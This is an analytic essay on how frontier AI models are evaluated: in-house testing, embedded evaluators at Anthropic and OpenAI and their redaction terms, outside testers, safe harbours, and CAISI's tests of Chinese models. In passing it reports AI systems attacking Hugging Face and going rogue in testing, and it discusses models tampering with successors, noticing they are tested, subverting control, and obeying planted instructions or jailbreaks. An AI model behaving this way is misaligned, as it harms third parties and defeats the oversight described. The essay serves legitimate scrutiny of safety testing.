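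Five days later David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years there, helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI was sprinting from launch to launch, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He objected to its habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appeared.

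Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and did not accuse them of bad faith. He argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson also pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

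OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. A spokesperson also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

The cancelled launch supports OpenAI's reply but doesn't refute Robinson. It shows that the company will stop a release when its tests give a clearly bad result. Robinson was complaining about everything that happens before that point, including how much time and care go into the work, and a company that stops clearly bad releases can still rush that work. One cancellation also doesn't show how many doubtful results OpenAI let through. Robinson was in a better position than almost anyone to know, having overseen a dozen of the reports, but he is one witness,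 and others who did the same work may disagree with him.

Some readers were suspicious of the motives of an OpenAI veteran who resigned. One proposed that anybody who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). That's a reasonable idea, but the employees who stay and sign the safety reports have at least as much reason to disclose their shares.

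### What internal separation can and cannot fix

Separating developers from testers works best against self-review and leaked test items. Engineers can't excuse faults in their own work when someone else grades it, or train a model to answer questions they have never seen. A separate team also leaves a record, so if the testers object in writing and the chief executive releases the model anyway, a board member or a court can later find out what each person knew.

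It does less about mistakes that everyone in the company shares. Suppose the developers miss 20 of every 100 faults in a model, and a separate team, working alone, would also miss 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, both teams would miss only 4 faults (20% of 20). But colleagues use the same software, read the same internal papers and often believe the same things about how models behave. If 10 of the 100 faults are invisible to anyone with those habits, each team misses those 10 and another 10 of the remaining 90. Both teams then miss about 11 faults:

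10 + 90 × (10/90)² ≈ 11.1

The second team still nearly halves the number of missed faults, which is worthwhile, but the reduction is much smaller than the simple calculation implied.

The testers and the builders also share an employer, which can dismiss either of them. In early October 2026 OpenAI said that it had parted with three employees, whom 爱范儿 describes as alignment and safety researchers, for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, replied that the kind of information mattered a great deal and that OpenAI had not explained enough. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was right, but a tester who is thinking of taking a worrying result outside the company will remember the case.

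Shares also give testers and developers a common interest. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock-market listings in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If a tester owns $2 million of her company's shares and a cancelled launch would lower their price by 3%, an honest report could cost her $60,000. Moving her to another department would not change that. The company could pay its testers entirely in cash, but it might then struggle to hire them. Testers paid in cash would still have some bias, since merely having a side shifted people's private valuations in the experiments by Moore and colleagues.

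A launch date can undermine a well-separated team even if nobody pressures the testers. If the finished model arrives nine days before release, they are likely to cut elicitation first, which makes a dangerous model look weak. The bank regulators partly address this problem by expecting validation before a model's first use. Where an urgent business need makes that impossible, they advise the bank to tell those affected about the model's limitations and to consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI company could similarly release an under-tested model to a few customers first, or it could set the launch date only after the tests are finished.

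Internal separation also leaves the company in control of publication. The chief executive may receive a complete and alarming report while the public gets a calm summary. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. METR has criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports for understating how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. Even the GPT-6.1 Astra decision became public through *The Wall Street Journal*, and OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards. Nobody outside the company knows whether or when it would otherwise have announced the test results.

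Industry groups told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to disclose the results. The groups had an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry is plausible. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, suggested to NTIA that companies testing their own models should at least state publicly which dangerous abilities they test for, how they test for them, and what they would do if they found one. A company could publish this before it had any results to hide, and readers would then notice if a promised result never appeared.

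## Outside evaluators working under agreement with the developer

An outside evaluator doesn't work for the developer's chief executive, and so avoids one of the main pressures on in-house testers. But outsiders need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the developer attaches conditions. How far readers can trust the evaluator depends a good deal on those conditions. Companies and evaluators argued about them for much of autumn 2026.

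### From final checks to embedded evaluators

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models to test. It describes this work as open-ended, meaning that the outside teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, the work covered areas including deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory experiments. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR raised concerns about how little time OpenAI had allowed for testing o3 and o4-mini, which was more rushed than METR's evaluation of the older o1.

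Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint (a saved version of a model) shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that isn't enough. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which testing the model alone can't show. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final model could not have caught it.

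Participating companies gave METR deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which private facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

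In September 2026, as details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed people well beyond the industry, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke days later of "editorial independence".

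The evaluators answered on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a group of twelve research organisations, and more than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
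- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's own staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact only within a time limit, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
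- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need protection from lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, apart from customers' data, and should be able to talk to staff one to one.

Several signatories work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they had an interest in generous terms. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are independent, pointing to the donors they share and the staff who have moved between them and the industry. The letter is still a useful standard, because most of its conditions would make it easier for outsiders to catch a bad evaluator as well as a bad developer.

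On the same day, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *The Next Web* reported that Anthropic was paying the firm and had said in the same announcement that evaluation shouldn't work this way.

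OpenAI published its own plan four days later. It wanted outside assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would also ask whether its training methods reward deception. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the plan gives developers time to fix problems before the assessors publish and lets them request redactions.

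### The dismissed researchers and the dispute over publication

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in early October were accused of sharing confidential information with METR, which they denied. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A technical contact has to share some information with evaluators, so the case depends on what OpenAI had permitted. The three later said they were worried that OpenAI was backing away from embedded evaluation. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and was therefore unlikely to side with the company, took the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

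Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people who knew about the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. According to Stan's (2026) summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies wanted strict control as late as 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

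Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its work. Evaluators it already knew, it said, choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. Firms new to the work are still getting to know Anthropic's models, so for now the company reviews their reports and has to sign them off. OpenAI denied wanting a say over entire reports. Its usual practice, it said, is to cut secret details, and evaluators can tell readers when the cuts were large.

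Anthropic's reason for treating new firms differently is only partly convincing. New firms do make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those by sending comments. The right to sign off gives Anthropic a veto over the firms that have the least reputation to protect and probably the most to gain from a second contract.

### The agreements of October and November

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that they have company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*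 (2026) adds that the company is also working with SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test that OpenAI used for o3, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. The AI Evaluator Forum lists SecureBio among the early adopters of AEF-1, the forum's standard for the terms of an evaluation.

On 5 November METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and each opened with the terms METR had worked under. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

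OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with four evaluators: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give the most detail. In a generally critical review, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's rules on disclosure and OpenAI's description of the work by METR and Goodfire.

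| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Access and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto over conclusions. In the November reports Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards, alignment assessments | Comparable to an employee's | No standard yet for how to report, Anthropic said in September |
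| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Transluce controls the text. OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six staff for four months, with pre-approved employees to talk to | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
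| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training through models' internals | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

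(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for good results.)

METR's access at Anthropic comes close to the letter's fifth condition, while the OpenAI pilots fall well short of it. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz is glad the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and he thinks it chose good evaluators. But he says they don't meet Altman's September promise, which Korbak called "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

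### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, so they could pick evaluators who lack expertise in the companies' worst problems. There is little sign that they do this, since OpenAI has asked Apollo to look for deception, which is Apollo's speciality.

The scope of the work matters more in these agreements. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run. If a model learned to cheat during a smaller run, METR could miss it even if its work on the largest run were flawless. OpenAI has also divided the topics among its evaluators, which makes good use of their skills but may leave no one responsible for finding a fault that falls between two assignments.

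Financial arrangements vary a lot. Transluce and its staff accept no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. The computing costs matter because thorough elicitation uses a lot of computing, so an evaluator who wants to push a model harder may have to ask the developer to pay for it. Apollo Research removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's rule is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it.

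Accenture is hard to fit under that rule. Anthropic is paying it, and it earns part of its income by helping businesses and governments use AI, so neither firm would gain from a report that frightened customers. Faculty's staff may also favour their client without noticing, as the agents did in the experiments by Moore and colleagues.

Goodfire's main readers are the OpenAI researchers who will use its findings, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like ordinary contract work. He also mentions a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its freedom, but the possibility of a sale still gives it an unusual reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

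OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce employees who come on site. It can reasonably screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but the same screening could keep out the people most likely to find problems. For example, a researcher who left OpenAI after an argument over safety might know where to look, but OpenAI could easily reject her over confidentiality.

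### Access, time and conversations with staff

Narrow access can produce a reassuring report without a single false sentence in it. Suppose a company's records contain three serious incidents, scattered at random, and the evaluators can read a fifth of the records. The chance that they miss all three is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Suppose a company's records contain three serious incidents, each in a different record. Evaluators who read a random fifth of the records would have about a 51% chance of missing all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If they could read four-fifths, the chance would be less than 1% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). In either case, evaluators who missed all three could truthfully report that they had found no serious incidents. The calculation assumes that the records are chosen at random, but in practice the company has a large say in which ones it hands over.

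Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. That should discourage OpenAI from refusing requests that readers would find reasonable. More access doesn't guarantee a useful result, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns against equating the two.

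One of the main reasons evaluators work on site is to talk to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff "help you find your blind spots". She complained that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

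Apollo also faces a restriction on using what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that her team dropped a test because the model kept failing it, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable, since the engineer may be wrong or may not know the whole story. But each request for an attestation would show OpenAI what its employees had been telling Apollo, which may discourage some of them from talking.

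The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging term in the Transluce agreement. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise inside the company, before release. The ban means the public won't see Transluce's results on the models to which that argument applies. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so they will at least reach people with some power to act on them.

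### Disputes and the next invitation

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly, which partly meets the letter's demand that evaluators be able to speak freely to the board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation has a say in the outcome. Delay also favours the company. In a six-week pilot, a dispute that delays the work by two weeks uses a third of the time, even if the evaluator wins.

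Evaluators also have to think about whether they will get another agreement. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, illustrates this with a story about an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company he is evaluating. He worries that a lukewarm report would lose him both the job and future evaluations, so he writes a favourable one. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does not cover pending job offers or address the incentive created by the prospect of future access.

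In the OpenAI pilots, Transluce and METR will both be writing about the company while hoping for further cooperation from it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't settled the details. METR's second assessment, a test of OpenAI's monitoring, rests on a preliminary agreement. Neither organisation needs the money, but an evaluator without access to the leading companies can't do much of the work it exists to do.

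However, evaluators, particularly nonprofits, have a reputation to protect, which gives them a reason to be candid. METR depends on donors who want candid reports, and it would lose them if they learned that it had published a soft one. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. In it, METR disagreed with the company about whether Anthropic's models might have passed one of the company's own warning thresholds. So an evaluator can publicly contradict the developer under these terms, but it is harder to say whether it would do so over something that threatened a product launch.

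### Trade secrets, security and rivals

The companies have good reasons to want some control. Anthropic says that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. A public description of how to get round a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do so. Reuters adds that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings, which makes their secrets very valuable.

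They also fear that embedded staff could carry those secrets to a competitor, which is plausible now that METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second seems reasonable for individuals. Applying it to whole organisations would have serious drawbacks, because few are qualified to do this work, and one that has seen inside two companies can notice when either takes weaker precautions than the other. Observers would be worse, since an employee is unlikely to speak frankly about a safety problem while a colleague takes notes.

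Evaluators can also have security problems. METR disclosed two notable incidents in 2026, and in one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. The theft put no secret model at risk, but a company about to hand over its internal records would be right to ask about it.

The same facts are often both a trade secret and evidence about risk, as one of Reuters' sources pointed out. A rival could use a description of how OpenAI rewards its models to copy a successful training method, but an evaluator needs that description to work out whether the rewards encourage deception. No general rule can separate the two uses, so somebody has to decide case by case, and the developer has a large say under all these agreements.

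The wording of the redaction clause therefore matters. The open letter would allow redactions only to protect a few named kinds of critical interest. The clause in OpenAI's agreement with Transluce covers intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include almost anything that an embedded evaluator learns. Apollo's terms rule out redactions made just because a finding is unfavourable, which helps, but a developer can usually find another reason. Even the open letter's wording would let developers redact a lot. Anthropic said it had cut METR's evidence to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, and it could probably defend many of those cuts as protecting intellectual property.

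### The right to report one's own restrictions

Since evaluators can't avoid redaction, they have negotiated the right to tell readers about it. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of its pilot. METR, Transluce and Apollo can all say publicly when a developer's restrictions affected their conclusions. This stops a developer from passing off a redacted report as complete. It also discourages redaction, because a notice that important evidence is missing looks bad.

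How much a reader learns from such a notice depends on how often the developer redacts for innocent reasons. Suppose there are 100 reports, and 20 of them contain evidence that would embarrass the developer. The developer cuts important evidence from 18 of those 20, and also from 40 of the other 80, to protect ordinary trade secrets. Then 58 reports carry a notice, and the share of them that hide something embarrassing is:

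18 / 58 ≈ 31%

That is only a little above the 20% the reader started with. If the developer had cut only 4 of the 80 harmless reports, the share would be 18 out of 22, or 82%. A developer that routinely redacts heavily makes the notices much less informative, whether or not it means to.

METR's reports go further than a bare notice by including a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see roughly where the gaps are, but METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the sensitive information. Much of the missing evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Readers have most reason to want a second opinion when evidence is this ambiguous. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it and have to rely on METR's judgement.

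The right to speak up also helps only if the evaluator is willing to use it. Transluce can speak up if restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions, but it has to decide for itself what counts as meaningful. An evaluator hoping to be invited back might describe a serious gap in mild language, and a reader who hasn't seen the full findings couldn't tell. In Transluce's case, the members of the Safety and Security Committee could, because they will have the full findings to compare with the published report.

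## Evaluators the developer does not choose, pay or control

An evaluator that has no agreement with the developer does not have to negotiate redactions or risk losing an invitation to test. It can choose its own tests and publish what it finds, but it usually sees only what the developer makes public.

### Ways to test without permission

The easiest way for outsiders to test a model is to open an ordinary account or pay for an API, which lets other software send questions to the model. Academics often do this. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 well-known models through the same five public safety benchmarks, because each developer had been reporting its own narrow selection of tests. They also pointed out that outsiders could not confirm the pre-release tests by METR and Apollo Research.

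Other testers examine the finished product, as a customer would. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asks chatbots about false stories that are spreading online. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), it tried ten such claims on 11 chatbots, which repeated them more than 28% of the time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested covertly so that companies couldn't give it special treatment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. But an evaluator that is independent of the developer can still withhold the details customers most want. GAO labelled the platforms A to D in its table of results, so readers can't tell which one did what.

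Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The developer can't see the questions, change the model during the test or close the tester's account. Testing through an API doesn't keep the questions private, because they go to the developer's computers, where the developer could study them or add them to its training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust an evaluator's independence or results without such privacy.

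A government can also give an inspector the legal power to demand access. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine settings and found public bodies heavily involved where the risks were most critical, as in aviation safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals, while private firms under public oversight could do the tests that need only questions and answers. They estimate that a public body in the EU or US might need hundreds of staff for this.

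### What public access can and cannot establish

Public access works well for questions about the product that people actually use. NewsGuard needs nothing from a company to show that the company's chatbot repeats a false story, and a sceptical reader can check the result by asking the chatbot the same question.

Even this kind of testing is difficult. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether chatbots give different health advice to different sorts of people, and whether they tell patients what they want to hear, but the project produced a list of obstacles instead of a measurement. The researchers built simulated users who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances. They couldn't determine which signals, such as cookies or earlier conversations, affected the answers, and they couldn't always reset a session to a clean start.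 Bot detection and request limits hindered large-scale testing. An API would have been easier to use, but it may leave out the personalisation they wanted to study. The companies also changed their models without giving them traceable version numbers, so a fault that a researcher documents may be gone before anyone else can check it.

Dangerous abilities are even harder to test from outside. Charnock and colleagues write that the safeguards on a released product can hide what the underlying model can do. If a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but its safeguards block half of the attempts at random, the tester will measure 30%. An older model that solved 40% with no safeguards would look more capable. The tester may therefore miss an ability that a criminal could use by bypassing the safeguards.

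Limits on requests also cause testers to miss dangerous behavior. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 conversations, a tester limited to 200 conversations has only an 18% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). With 5,000 conversations, the chance is above 99%.

Too little information or time can also cause false alarms. A tester might get a harmful answer through the API without knowing that the company's app has an extra filter that would have blocked it. A tester short of time might mistake a scoring bug for a large gain in ability. Charnock and colleagues expect more time, access and background information to reduce both kinds of error.

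Money also limits what outside evaluators can test. One tester told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a responsible test of whether models can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

So the more independent an evaluator is, the less access it tends to have, though this is not inevitable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more outside scrutiny, and that secure facilities can provide that access with limited risk to security. It also reports that existing arrangements fall short of what is technically possible. In principle, a law could give such access to evaluators the developer did not choose.

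### Terms of service and the proposed safe harbour

A tester with an ordinary account is bound by the terms of service, which can forbid the test. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, the leading companies' terms legally prohibit outside research on safety and trustworthiness. For example, they bar researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (tricking them past their safeguards) to assess threats to national security. A researcher who does it anyway risks a ban or a lawsuit.

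For most researchers the ban is the more likely problem, and it can end a project suddenly. The power to ban also gives the developer some influence over people it neither chose nor paid. A company could tolerate rule-breaking by friendly testers but enforce the same rules against a critic.

The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith and within certain rules. Software companies have made such promises to people who look for security flaws. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to do the same for safety research.

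The most concrete result so far is the standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne published in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). HackerOne connects businesses with hackers who report flaws. According to the company, organisations that adopt the safe harbor agree not to take legal action, to give limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim against them. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* adds that the safe harbor applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A hospital could therefore authorise tests of a chatbot it runs, but not of the underlying model if another company owns and controls it.

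Adoption is voluntary, so a company that doesn't want scrutiny can decline. Five months after the launch, Gorijavolu and colleagues wrote that researchers still had no reliable way to get permission. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbour into the evaluator's agreement with the developer, provided the evaluator stays within the authorised scope. That would protect contracted evaluators, but not a university group that has no agreement. Even a universal safe harbour would not require developers to tell researchers which version of a model they were testing, or to switch off the safeguards that hide its abilities.

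### How CAISI tests Chinese models

An evaluator can be independent of a developer and still want a particular result. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, can test Chinese models that are free to download without the consent of the companies that made them, and those companies have no say in what it publishes. But CAISI is part of a government competing with China over AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate China's leading models and publish the results, and CAISI describes itself as a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

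Its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. CAISI reported that:

- the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model
- DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, against 8% for the American models
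- software agents built on that model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". No benchmark could establish that last claim, and readers who see it alongside the results have good reason to wonder what would have happened to a report that favoured DeepSeek. The choice of tests is also open to objection. Testing whether Chinese models repeat their government's line is fair, but the published findings include no matching test of whether American models repeat the US government's line.

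But CAISI has published results that don't fit Lutnick's account. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, higher than every American model in the table. CAISI's summary was less positive than the scores, calling Kimi "only a modest improvement" on an older DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Kimi matched that model on one hacking test but scored 14 points higher on the other.

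CAISI (2026) described its method more fully when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It put all the models on one scale by treating them as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and:

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts the abilities into points, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 scored close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

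CAISI took some sensible precautions against bias. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It included two tests with non-public questions, to guard against contamination. And it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores, to make sure it was running the model properly.

The figure of eight months still depends on CAISI's choices. It weighted five subject areas equally, so a benchmark that is alone in its area can count for more than one that shares its area. DeepSeek V4 was level with GPT-5.5 on one of the three mathematics tests and 3 points behind on the other two. It was 39 points behind on the only hacking test and 33 behind on the only test of abstract reasoning. Equal weighting is reasonable, but other reasonable weights would give a different number of months.

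CAISI also said that, according to DeepSeek's data, V4 matched American models only two months old. This made the company look more boastful than it had been. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's technical paper put the gap at three to six months, and also mentions estimates of an American lead of roughly seven months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to those, so any national bias in its overall score is probably small. CAISI also reported that V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that deserves extra credence because it went against the institute's interest.

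In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, for hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models. That is the right way to compare underlying ability, but a criminal can't buy those models without safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which model would be most useful to a criminal, and the institutes were right to call it preliminary.

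Politicians and newspapers can make the same gap between American and Chinese AI sound large or small. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. This is compatible with a lag of several months, since models released far apart can score within a few points of each other on an easy benchmark. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, and warned that the models might have security properties that ordinary evaluations would miss. That may well be true, but a good test result will not do much to reassure anyone who believes it.

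National interest affects some parts of CAISI's work more than others. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and rerun the public benchmarks, so a false score would be easy to expose. Readers have more reason to be careful with the non-public tests, the measures of propaganda and the wording of the summaries.

### Early access to American models

The government institutes are in a weaker position with American companies, whose best models mostly cannot be downloaded. CAISI and the UK institute can test these models before release only if the developer cooperates, under voluntary agreements. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and Apollo Research had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

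On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models before releasing them. Within a week the details had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The agreements may have continued unchanged, but the public could no longer read the announcement there.

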